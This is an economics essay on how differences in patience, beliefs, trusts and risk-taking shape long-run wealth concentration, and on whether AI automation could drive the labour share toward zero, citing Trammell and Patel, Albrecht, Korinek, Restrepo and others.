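| 50% | 71% | 91% |
| 90% | 91% | 98% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 100% | tends to 100% | tends to 100% |

Longer lives have the same effect as closer resemblance between parents and children, because wealth passes to heirs less often. Reichlin (2020) similarly warns in *Social welfare, parental altruism, and inequality* that inequality may grow large when differences in parental altruism persist.

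Parents can also choose the heir. *Heterogeneous dynasties and the political economy of public debt* models altruistic parents who can tell which of their children are selfish and take this into account in their bequests. If every parent had three children and left everything to a patient one whenever possible, patient heirs would receive 87.5% of estates, and the patient half of the population would own 91% of the wealth. The equal sharing that Menchik found suggests most parents don't do this.

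### Trusts, foundations and the law

A founder can also restrict what later owners may spend. An entail on land let each heir live off the estate but not sell it or choose who inherited it next. Virginia abolished entails in 1776, and England has barred new ones since 1997.

Trusts now serve much the same purpose. Trustees own the property and manage it for the beneficiaries on the founder's terms. If those terms allow a payout of 2% of the fund each year, the fund grows like the fortune of a household with a discount rate of 2% and a γ of 1, however impatient the beneficiaries are. Most American states enforce "spendthrift" clauses, which stop beneficiaries from selling their future payments. A fortune in a perpetual trust of this kind belongs in the bottom row of the table, where patience always passes down with the money.

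Traditional English law prevented this with the rule against perpetuities, which in effect limited most private trusts to about a century. English trusts may now last 125 years. South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, and many other American states have since abolished or loosened it. Nevada allows trusts to last 365 years, and Florida allows 1,000.

Tax law adds to the advantage of American trusts. In 2026 a person can put $15 million into a long-lasting trust free of federal gift and estate tax, and the fund owes no such tax when later beneficiaries die. Growing at 3% a year, the fund would reach $288 million after a century. A 40% tax at each of three deaths during that century would leave $62 million.

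Other countries tax such funds at fixed intervals. Britain charges many trusts up to 6% of their value every ten years, or at most about 0.6% a year. Germany taxes family foundations every 30 years as if the founder's wealth had passed to two children.

Even a fund that heirs can't touch may grow more slowly than its founder expected. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young craftsmen at 5% interest for 200 years. He planned for large payments to the cities after a century and expected each fund to end with about £4 million, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his time. In 1990 Boston's fund had about $5 million and Philadelphia's had about $2 million.

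Charitable foundations can last forever, but American law requires private ones to spend about 5% of their investment assets each year. A foundation that pays out this minimum therefore accumulates no faster than a household with a discount rate of 5% and a γ of 1. If it earns 5% after inflation, it stays the same size. In an economy growing by 2% a year, its size relative to the economy then halves every 35 years. Donor-advised funds, accounts that donors open with a public charity, have no such minimum, so donors can let them grow indefinitely.

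## Accurate beliefs against patience in asset markets

A trust that never spends its capital can still lose it through bad investments. When investors disagree about the future, they bet against each other, and the bets move wealth from those who forecast badly to those who forecast well. An impatient investor with good forecasts may therefore outlast a patient one with bad forecasts.

### The market selection hypothesis

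In the early 1950s, critics of economic theory pointed out that managers lack the information to maximise profits. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman replied that firms which happen to act like profit maximisers will prosper, while the others will lose their resources. In the 1960s, Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied similar reasoning to asset markets, arguing that better forecasters should get richer, so that prices come to reflect their opinions. Blume and Easley, who trace this history in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), had earlier coined the term "market selection hypothesis" for the idea that markets shift wealth towards rational decision-makers.

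The argument can fail even for firms. Blume and Easley cite a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximise their expected discounted dividends almost surely go bankrupt, while firms that follow other rules may survive.

A trader *vanishes* if its consumption tends to zero, and *survives* otherwise. In a growing economy, the definition uses its share of total consumption instead. Survival is a weak condition, since a survivor may own almost nothing most of the time as long as it keeps recovering.

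### How bets move wealth

Blume and Easley's main example has two possible events in each period, such as heads and tails. Traders can buy a claim on each event that pays out if the event happens. Each trader has a γ of 1, so they save a fixed fraction of their wealth and divide the savings between the claims according to their beliefs. A trader who thinks heads has a 60% chance puts 60% of their savings on heads.

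Suppose the coin is fair and, of two equally rich traders, one believes the chance of heads is 50% and the other believes it is 60%. The price of a bet on heads reflects their average belief, weighted by wealth, which is 55%. After heads, the accurate trader's wealth falls by a sixth relative to the other's. After tails, it rises by a quarter. One head and one tail therefore raise the accurate trader's relative wealth by about 4%, or about 2% per flip on average. Prices affect both traders equally, so they drop out of the comparison, as the interest rate did when traders differed only in patience.

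The average gain per flip equals the relative entropy of the mistaken belief, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

I = sum of p × ln(p/q) over all events

where p is the true probability of an event and q is the trader's estimate. Here I is 2.04%. A trader's long-run prospects depend on

ln(β) − I

and every trader whose value is below the highest in the market vanishes.

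The discount factors are again 0.94 and 0.91, as in earlier examples, and one period lasts a year. If the impatient trader knows the coin is fair and the patient one believes heads has a 60% chance, the patient trader still ends up with all the wealth. The market price of heads then settles at 60%, so selection has made prices less accurate. The impatient trader would win only if the patient one put the chance of heads above about 62.5% or below about 37.5%.

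### What the theorems require

*Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni 2000) and *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley 2006) prove much more general versions. With complete markets, each trader's discounted marginal utility is now multiplied by the probability the trader gave to the events that occurred, and these products stay in fixed proportion across traders, as discounted marginal utilities do when only patience differs. A trader who keeps giving low probabilities to what happens therefore loses consumption in the same way as an impatient one, as long as total consumption has an upper limit.

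If all traders have the same beliefs, survival depends only on their discount factors, and the most patient trader eventually owns all the wealth. If all traders are equally patient, survival depends only on how accurate their beliefs are. In both cases, attitudes to risk do not affect survival, provided total consumption stays between fixed bounds.

Traders with equal values of ln(β) − I may both survive, but their shares of wealth keep fluctuating. If two equally patient traders put a fair coin's chance of heads at 40% and 60%, each will own nearly everything at some times and almost nothing at others. Blume and Easley also found that when there are four or more possible events, a trader can tie for the highest value and still see their share shrink to zero, because whichever events happen unusually often, someone with more extreme beliefs gains more.

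### Traders who learn

A trader who starts out ignorant loses wealth while learning. Suppose two equally rich traders bet on flips of a fair coin. One knows the coin is fair, while the other initially considers every possible bias equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. The learner typically has about a fifth of the other's wealth after 100 flips and 2% after 10,000. The learner's beliefs converge to the truth, but too slowly to keep the learner's share of wealth from falling toward zero. Blume and Easley show that among Bayesians who all eventually learn the truth, those with more unknown quantities to estimate lose their share in the same way.

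Patience easily makes up for this kind of loss, because the loss from learning grows with the logarithm of time, whereas the benefit of patience grows in proportion to time. Only a permanent error in beliefs can offset a permanent difference in patience. If the learner's discount rate were one percentage point per flip lower, the learner would catch up after about 190 flips and eventually own everything.

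*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) compares Bayesians with no-regret learners, whose average results approach those of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, even if they have no correct model of the market. A no-regret learner can vanish if it competes with a Bayesian who has the true model among a few candidates. But a Bayesian whose models are all slightly wrong eventually loses to the no-regret learner, though this can take a long time. If a trader is certain that a fair coin has a 52% chance of heads, the learner from the previous example needs about 4,300 flips to overtake that trader.

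### The Kelly rule

An investor with good forecasts can still do badly by betting too much or too little. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what fraction of their wealth a gambler should bet to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. The Kelly rule is to maximise the average logarithm of the return.

Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a bet on heads pays even money.

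| Fraction of wealth bet each round | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth rate per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin at the first tail |

The Kelly bet is 20% of wealth. Someone who bets 40% has twice the expected return, but that return comes from a few very lucky runs, and almost everyone who bets this much eventually loses nearly everything.

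For an investor who can trade continuously, the key quantity is the reward per unit of risk, S, also called the Sharpe ratio. This is the average return on risky assets above the safe rate, divided by their volatility. If the investor's portfolio has a volatility of v and the investor spends a fraction ρ of wealth each year, the fortune's long-run growth rate is

r + Sv − v²/2 − ρ

where r is the safe return. Growth is fastest when v equals S. With an S of 0.3, this adds 4.5 percentage points a year to the safe return. An investor with a discount rate of 1% who holds only safe assets therefore falls behind a Kelly investor with a discount rate of 4%, by about 1.5 points a year. Taking twice the Kelly risk is just as bad as taking none.

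Sandroni describes a 1992 result by Blume and Easley that if everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth, investors who follow the Kelly rule end up with everything. If nobody follows the rule, the winners need not be the best forecasters. For example, an investor with a γ of 2 takes only half the Kelly risk. If this investor thought S was 0.6 when it was really 0.3, they would mistakenly take exactly the Kelly risk, and their wealth would grow 1.1 points a year faster than that of an equally cautious investor who knew the true value.

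Overestimating returns no longer helps an investor accumulate wealth when people choose how much to save. With a γ of 2, the mistaken investor feels richer and spends an extra 3.4% of their wealth each year. On balance, their wealth grows more than two percentage points a year slower than that of an investor with accurate beliefs. This is why risk-taking matters so much when saving rates are fixed, but not at all in the theorems of 2000 and 2006, where people choose how much to save.

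### Yan's survival index

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, extended the analysis to an economy that grows without limit. Investors disagree permanently about the growth rate, and only the one with the lowest *survival index* survives. Cvitanić, Jouini and colleagues (2011), in *Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents*, analyse the same model and give the index as

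ρ + γg + ε²/2

where g is the average growth rate of the logarithm of total consumption. The error ε is the difference between the growth rate an investor expects and the true one, divided by the volatility of growth. It also equals the investor's error about the reward per unit of risk.

The last term follows from the growth formula above. An investor with a γ of 1 who misjudges S by ε chooses a volatility that is wrong by ε, which lowers the growth rate of their fortune by ε²/2, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. An error of 0.2 lowers growth by 2% a year, as much as a discount rate two percentage points higher would. If the volatility of growth is 2%, an error of 0.2 means expecting growth of 2.4% a year when the true rate is 2%.

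The middle term represents a household's dislike of uneven consumption. In a growing economy, a household with a high γ wants to consume more now because it expects to be richer later. The term matters even without risk. The two households in an earlier example have discount rates of 2% and 3% and γs of 2 and 1. They grow equally fast only if the economy grows by 1%, which gives both an index of 4%.

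The next table assumes that g is 2%.

| Discount rate | γ | Error | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0 | 4.0% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.1 | 3.5% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.2 | 5.0% |
| 1% | 2 | 0 | 5.0% |

If all four investors traded with one another, the investor in the second row would end up with all the wealth despite having permanently wrong beliefs. Yan similarly finds that slight differences in preferences can let an irrational investor dominate.

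The effect of γ depends on what people compare their consumption with. In *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011), people judge their consumption against a standard set by others. If this comparison matters enough to them, the most risk-averse people survive, whereas in Yan's model growth favours the least risk-averse.

### How long selection takes

Yan's calibrations suggest that selection is "excessively slow" if investors differ only in their beliefs. This is because a mistaken investor can be lucky for a very long time. If two equally patient investors start with equal wealth and have a γ of 1, the logarithm of their wealth ratio moves in the accurate investor's favour by an average of ε²/2 a year, with a volatility of ε. The table shows the chance that the accurate investor is ahead.

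| Error | Equivalent impatience | After 50 years | After 200 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 points | 64% | 76% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 2 points | 76% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 12.5 points | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture with computer code, simulates the case in the first row. After 200 years, the accurate investor was ahead in 78% of the 50 simulated histories.

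The wealth ratio in this example measures how much better one investor's beliefs fit the evidence so far than the other's, so the errors that take longest to reduce an investor's share of wealth are also the ones that investor would find hardest to notice. With an error of 0.1, it would take about 400 years of data to reject the mistaken belief by the usual statistical standard.

Selection is much faster when investors make many separate mistakes. *High-Speed Natural Selection in Financial Markets with Large State Spaces* (Fedyk and Walden) contrasts this case with earlier findings that selection takes hundreds of years. In a calibration in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013), an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years.

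Errors about independent risks add up. An error of 0.1 about one risk costs an investor 0.5% a year, but the same error about each of 25 risks costs 12.5% a year. After 25 years, that typically leaves the investor with about 4% of an accurate rival's wealth. The investor loses this much only by acting on all 25 opinions, and someone with the same opinions who bought an index fund would lose far less.

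### When accurate traders can't bet against mistaken ones

Accurate traders profit from other people's errors only if they can take the other side of the bet. Blume and Easley construct an incomplete market in which they can't. Two traders have the same discount factor and a γ of 0.5, and can save only by buying one asset, which doubles their money every period. One trader knows this, while the other always expects their money to triple. The accurate trader saves 25% of their wealth each period and the optimist saves 37.5%. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by half each period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader holds less than 2% of the total after ten periods.

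If the traders could also buy and sell a claim that pays only when the asset triples, the accurate trader could sell it to the optimist and keep the money every time. The optimist's share of wealth would then shrink toward zero.

The optimist wins only because γ is below 1. If γ is 1, expected returns don't affect how much either trader saves. If γ is above 1, which many economists think is more realistic, traders who expect high returns save less, so a pessimist would win.

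Excessive fear of losing one's wage has a similar effect. In the earlier example of income risk, a household with a discount factor of 0.94, a 5% return and a 2% yearly chance of losing its wage wanted a reserve of 18 years' wages. If it wrongly believed the chance was 4%, it would want almost 30. So without insurance, a household can end up richer than an equally patient neighbour because it is too pessimistic.

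Complete markets may not be desirable, because they let people lose nearly everything on bets that each side expects to win. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to compare market structures when people disagree, and describes circumstances in which borrowing limits or transaction costs do some good.

### Survival in crowds and costly accuracy

In a 1991 paper, Bradford De Long and colleagues argued that reckless traders could survive as a group even if each was likely to fail, because a lucky few would become enormously rich. Blume and Easley reply that this is true only with infinitely many traders. In the Kelly example, the combined wealth of gamblers who bet 40% should grow by 8% per round, twice as fast as the wealth of Kelly gamblers. But a thousand gamblers with independent coins can expect their combined wealth to stay near this path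 for only about 100 rounds, and a million gamblers for about 200. After that, the group is too small to include anyone as lucky as the average requires. Blume and Easley are right about the very long run, but a large group of reckless traders can do well for a long time.

Accuracy may also cost more than it is worth. If research costs 1% of an investor's wealth each year and removes an error of 0.1, it saves only 0.5%, so an investor who skips the research will tend to get richer. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) presents an evolutionary model in which less rational traders persist or disappear depending on how the types affect each other's results and on differences in the frictions they face. The model uses replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads when it does better than average. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley objected that economists often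 adopt this equation because of its history in game theory, without showing that traders imitate one another in that way. The argument about research costs avoids this objection because it assumes only that wealth compounds.

### When attitudes to risk and time differ

In standard preferences, γ measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, separates the two, using α for the dislike of risk and γ only for the dislike of uneven consumption over time. Borovička finds that if α is greater than γ, investors with different beliefs can coexist for a broad range of plausible parameter values, and the investor with less accurate beliefs can dominate.

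QuantEcon considers a case where two equally patient investors have a γ of 0.67. One has accurate beliefs, and the other overestimates growth by half a percentage point a year, an error of 0.25. With standard preferences, this error would put the optimist at a disadvantage of 3.1% a year, and the optimist's share of wealth would fall toward zero.

| Dislike of risk, α | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
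| Below 0.39 | One investor dominates, and luck decides which |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | The accurate investor dominates |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both survive |
| Above 10.7 | The optimist dominates |

To see why both can survive, suppose α is 5 and the optimist has lost almost everything, so that the accurate investor alone determines prices. The optimist borrows to hold risky assets worth 3.5 times their wealth. Relative to the accurate investor's, the optimist's wealth grows 0.50 points a year faster because of the reward for this extra risk, and 0.23 points slower because of the extra volatility. The optimist also saves more because they expect high returns, which adds 0.55 points. In total, the optimist's wealth grows 0.8 points a year faster and starts to recover.

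If instead the accurate investor has almost no wealth, the optimist's beliefs make risky assets too expensive. The accurate investor sells them short and also recovers by about 0.8 points a year. Each investor does better when the other sets the prices.

This can also protect less patient investors. In the same example, an investor's wealth grows about 1.5 points more slowly for each point added to their discount rate, because γ is 0.67. Either investor could therefore have a discount rate about half a point higher than the other's and still survive. The protection disappears if the two agree about the future, as AI investors with similar forecasts might, because then neither can profit from the other's errors.

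Easley and Yang study investors who are especially averse to losses. These investors can survive if they differ from other investors in patience or in willingness to shift consumption over time. Otherwise they slowly lose their share of wealth, but they stop affecting prices sooner because they withdraw from the stock market.

The investors in Borovička's model never revise their beliefs. About 64 years of data would be enough to reject the optimist's belief in the example at the usual significance level, so the result is more convincing for a few decades of trading than for family lines that last forever. If the optimist learned, the disagreement that lets the less patient investor keep some wealth would gradually disappear.

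## What happens when automation removes wages

Most of the protections described so far depend on wages. A borrowing limit stops the impatient from selling their future wages, income risk gives them a reason to save, and newcomers who own nothing can work for wages. If machines could do everything people do, wages might shrink to a negligible part of income, and the less patient would need some other income to avoid losing nearly everything.

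### Why capital accumulation has limited itself

As long as production needs workers, capital becomes less scarce relative to labour as owners accumulate it. If the capital in the two-household economy doubled, its net return would fall from 6.4% to 2.3% and wages would rise by 28%.

Whether owners gain as a group depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. Capital and labour are gross complements if σ is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1. The table shows the effect of doubling capital when capital's initial share of income is 36%. Owners' income is before depreciation.

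| σ | New capital share | Change in owners' total income | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | −26% | +49% |
| 1 | 36% | +28% | +28% |
| 2 | 44% | +63% | +15% |
| Perfect substitutes | 53% | +100% | none |

In the first row, owners have twice as much capital and earn a quarter less from it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that something like this has kept inequality in check. They compare capital owners to people who own the oases in a desert. If the oasis owners all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that their combined income drops.

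Trammell and Patel cite a 2019 review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, a smaller share of income also tends to go to capital in those with more capital per worker. Growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries, whereas if capital could easily replace labour, it could sustain growth by itself, and each invention could permanently raise the growth rate.

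In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty took the opposite view, noting that the capital share in Britain and France dipped in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was unusually scarce. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital heavily then, and that the pattern may reverse if one excludes housing and accounts properly for depreciation and prices. The evidence that capital and labor are complements is much stronger, but it comes from machines that needed people to run them, so it has little bearing on machines that don't.

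### What a smaller labour share does to the impatient

In Becker's steady state, the impatient household consumes its wage, and the patient one consumes an equal wage plus whatever capital income is left after depreciation. This is a fraction ρ/(ρ + δ) of capital income, where ρ is the patient household's discount rate and δ is the depreciation rate. If a is the capital share, the impatient household's share of all consumption is therefore

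((1 − a)/2) / ((1 − a) + aρ/(ρ + δ))

The patient household's discount rate is 6.4%, as before. The last column assumes that capital wears out or becomes obsolete much faster.

| Capital share | Impatient household's share of consumption, 5% depreciation | The same, 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 38% | 46% |
| 60% | 27% | 40% |
| 80% | 15% | 29% |
| 90% | 8% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

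Fast depreciation helps the impatient household relative to the owners, because the owners must spend more of their gross income replacing equipment. But at a capital share of 99%, the borrowing limit gives the household very little protection. A large owner's restraint would not leave the household any capital either, since in the earlier example it stopped doing so at a capital share of about 73%.

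A household's share of consumption can fall while its wage rises. Suppose the labour share falls from 64% to 10% while output per worker grows tenfold. Wages then rise by 56%, even though the impatient household's share of consumption falls from 38% to 8%. Trammell and Patel accept that wages may become very high in absolute terms after full automation, but their argument is about who owns the economy.

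### Trammell and Patel's argument

Trammell and Patel assume that AI and robots will eventually make labour unnecessary for producing the things people value. Even if some people still have jobs, additional machines stay useful and the share of income going to their owners rises towards 100%, as long as capital is abundant and everything people buy has a machine-made alternative that they accept as a fairly close substitute.

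As wages lose importance, the distribution of income comes to resemble the distribution of capital, which is much more unequal. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The richest 1% of households own 54% of household-held public stock, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. Poorer Americans have much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which would be little use to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return from then on.

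Wealth inequality will probably keep rising, because the rich tend to save more and can buy into fast-growing private firms that are closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. In the past, faster accumulation by the rich lowered returns and raised wages, which limited inequality, but full automation would remove that correction.

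The argument also assumes that there is no large-scale redistribution, destructive war or generation of heirs who spend everything. Heirs who squandered a fortune could never earn it back by working, so Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts and other means to restrict how their descendants use the money.

On these premises, the economy would end up belonging to people who start richest, are the most patient or save as if they were, take roughly the risks that the Kelly rule recommends, and can commit themselves and their heirs to continuing this strategy. Anyone who starts with little would need to take unusually large risks to have a chance of catching up, and would probably lose everything.

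Poor countries would have a similar problem. Trammell and Patel cite a 2021 paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, which explains that these countries have been able to catch up because they have plenty of underused labour, which imported equipment and know-how can quickly make more productive. Once machines can replace that labour, countries' incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

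Patience alone would produce this outcome slowly. In the earlier example, a one-point gap in discount rates took 460 years to raise the patient household's share of wealth from half to 99%. A five-point gap in returns would do it in 92 years. If the return were 50% and one household always reinvested 60% of its income while another reinvested 40%, the first would reach 99% in 46 years. Saving habits and access to good investments therefore matter more than differences in patience in determining how soon a few people would own nearly everything.

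At very high interest rates, an American foundation could easily grow while paying out the required minimum of 5% a year, so Trammell and Patel are partly right that the minimum would become "close to meaningless". But relative to a fortune whose owner spends only 2% a year, the foundation would still halve in size every 23 years.

### What endless accumulation requires

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. He sees only two ways for the labour share to fall to zero. Machines could be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or σ could be above 1 while capital grows without limit relative to labour. Capital grows without limit only if its gross return always exceeds depreciation plus savers' discount rate. AI hardware becomes obsolete quickly, so Albrecht suggests depreciation might be 30% a year. With a discount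 rate of 3%, the gross return would have to stay above 33% forever. If it ever fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with a capital share of 70% or 80%.

The two-household economy shows how demanding this is. Its gross return is 11.4%, just enough to cover the patient household's discount rate and 5% depreciation. If σ rose to 2 and capital grew without limit, the gross return would fall towards 4.1%, too low for anyone to keep accumulating. For accumulation to continue forever, the productivity of all inputs would have to rise at least 2.8-fold, or 8.9-fold with 30% depreciation.

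Productivity growth of 2% a year would meet these conditions in about 52 and 110 years respectively, and AI might make productivity grow faster. Albrecht is right that easy substitution isn't enough on its own, but it is harder to see why the condition would never be met. His stronger point is that if production also needs land, energy or materials whose supply can't grow, the return on capital may eventually fall even if labour no longer matters.

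Labour doesn't necessarily become worthless when machines are perfect substitutes for it, contrary to another of Albrecht's claims. Doubling capital in that case leaves wages unchanged, and the labour share falls only because capital income grows (see the last row of the first table).

### What people could still earn

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes output after full automation as

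Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where A is productivity, K is ordinary capital, L is labour, and M is the AI systems and robots that do human work. Labour and machines simply add up, so an employer will pay a worker no more than it costs to use a machine that does the same job. Suppose such a machine costs $100,000, loses 30% of its value each year, and has to earn a net return of 10%. Leaving out energy, using it costs $40,000 a year, and so the wage can't exceed $40,000. If the machine's price dropped to $10,000, the maximum wage would drop to $4,000.

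In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages and the same conclusion about the labour share. He assumes that computers can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed without holding back growth. Energy production and science might be bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality might be supplementary.

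In his model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated, although people may still do some of it alongside machines. Some supplementary work may stay unautomated because it pays too little to justify the computing power. In both cases, the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker caps that worker's wage. Average wages end up higher than before full automation, but they stop growing with output, and the labour share tends to zero.

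Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations per second and the human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain has, replacing eight billion people would take at least 80,000 times the computing power that now exists. Capacity would have to grow by that much before labour's share of income was certain to be below half, which would take at least 16 years if capacity doubled every year. Labour's share could fall much sooner if AI could do the work with less computing power than a brain.

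Wages rise on average in Restrepo's model partly because production needs only labour and computing power. Workers could keep producing what they produced before, so they can't end up worse off as a group. In practice, workers also need land, buildings and equipment that belong to others, and the owners might prefer to use them with machines. The result is therefore only weak reassurance about wages.

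*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) includes capital of this kind. In its model, wages depend on a race between automation, which displaces workers, and capital accumulation, which makes them scarcer again. Some automation raises wages, but too much lowers them. In the paper's two scenarios for human-level AI, machines take over all tasks within 5 or 20 years, and wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. In another simulation, wages collapse but recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again. This recovery is possible only if some work still requires people.

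Some researchers expect that some work will always need people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if some essential physical task can never be automated, and physical work accounts for a constant fraction β of the value of output, the labour share settles at β. With a β of 20%, the impatient household in the two-household case would keep 15% of consumption, however much computing power there was. This holds only if the task is impossible to automate, because if automating it were merely very expensive, growing computing power would eventually make it worthwhile.

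*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will have to check what AI produces, because without enough human checking, AI agents would produce work that looks useful but damages the economy's capital. People would therefore keep valuable jobs verifying work, setting goals and accepting legal liability. The argument depends on checking remaining much harder to automate than the work itself. If AI could reliably check its own output, wages for checking couldn't exceed the cost of using a machine. Jobs that involve accepting liability may last longer, because the law can require a person to accept it regardless of what machines can do.

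### The labour share so far

American workers' share of income in nonfarm businesses had already fallen to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the share in the third quarter was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, a drop of a little less than one percentage point.

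A broader measure from the Commerce Department is even lower. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up less than half of gross domestic income, which puts 2026 on track to be the only such year since 1929. The two figures differ partly because the Bureau's measure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work.

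With a labour share of 52.8% and 5% depreciation, the consumption formula gives the impatient household 33% of consumption instead of 38%. AI probably caused little of this modest loss. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said that the labour share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026). This decades-long fall doesn't show that machines have begun to replace labour in the way Trammell and Patel expect.

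### Whether property would be secure

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he thinks they leave the important premises unstated. These are that people still own most capital, make sensible decisions about it, and have governments that enforce their claims however large the claims become. Mowshowitz doubts that any of this would last if AI were more capable than people at everything. If AI systems could own property, he expects they would come to own nearly all of it.

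The objection applies to every model of saving in which one household ends up with everything, because each assumes that someone will enforce that household's ownership for centuries. But a failure of enforcement would do little to help less patient households, since a government that could no longer protect a billionaire's shares probably couldn't protect a small pension either. People have always carried their ability to work with them, but someone who lives on shares or public payments depends entirely on others to respect those claims.

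Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep political power without being needed for production, since power may also come from the ability to cause destruction. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, whom Mowshowitz quotes approvingly, replies that people would lose that ability too. Mowshowitz concludes that supporting people without capital would then amount to charity, but he thinks it would be cheap, because a very small tax on such a rich economy could keep everyone in great comfort.

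### Land and small shareholdings

Unlike machines, land and other natural resources can't be multiplied, so they might hold their value. Trammell and Patel estimate that these resources earn about 5% of world income. If governments taxed away all of this income and divided it equally, the less patient half of the population would receive 2.5% of world income. The resources' share might eventually rise towards 100% if robot factories and solar panels filled the planet, but Trammell and Patel think this is a long way off.

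Owning land privately wouldn't protect impatient agents, because they could sell it, as they sell their capital in Becker's model. Land gives them a lasting income only if they can't sell their claim to it, for example because the government owns the land or taxes the rent.

Shares have the same weakness, and many people own too few to live on. Someone without a wage who needs $15,000 a year and earns a 5% return must have $300,000 to avoid running out. At a 20% return, $75,000 is enough, but $50,000 lasts only about five and a half years. Anyone who starts with less than the required amount ends up with nothing, even if they are the most patient person in the economy. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no stock in 2022. Cheaper goods would reduce the amount required, but not to zero.

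Above the threshold, small owners could get much richer even as their share of total wealth fell, like the less patient household in the linear economy. With a return of 20% and a γ of 1, owners with a discount rate of 3% would raise their consumption by 17% a year if basic needs were a negligible part of their spending.

### Taxes and public payments

Korinek proposes giving displaced workers a small part of the rapidly growing output. Like a wage in Becker's model, this payment lasts only if recipients can't borrow against it. It must also grow with the economy to preserve their share.

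How the government raises the money matters too. Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive tax on capital, which they call "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht replies that such a tax lowers wages as long as production still needs workers. Owners save less until the after-tax return rises back to their discount rate, and workers are less productive because they have less capital to work with.

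In the two-household economy, both sides are partly right. Suppose the government taxes net capital income at 30% and gives all the revenue to the impatient household. With a capital share of 36%, wages eventually fall by 11%, but the impatient household's total consumption rises by 8%. With a capital share of 90%, capital falls by 88%, and the impatient household ends up consuming 35% less than before, even though it receives all the revenue. Its share of consumption still rises from 8% to 33%, because the patient household's consumption falls far more.

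A capital tax in a highly automated economy can therefore greatly reduce inequality and still make the poor poorer in the long run. Losses on this scale would take generations to build up, and the impatient household would gain in the meantime. If wages had disappeared completely, the household would have no wages to lose, but the tax would slow economic growth, so the payments it receives would grow more slowly too.

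Owners can also move their capital abroad, which high returns make easier. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor who has equal capital in two countries and redirects all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5%, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At 100%, this takes a year. They therefore think that an effective capital tax would need international agreement, and that automation would make such agreement more valuable and harder to reach.

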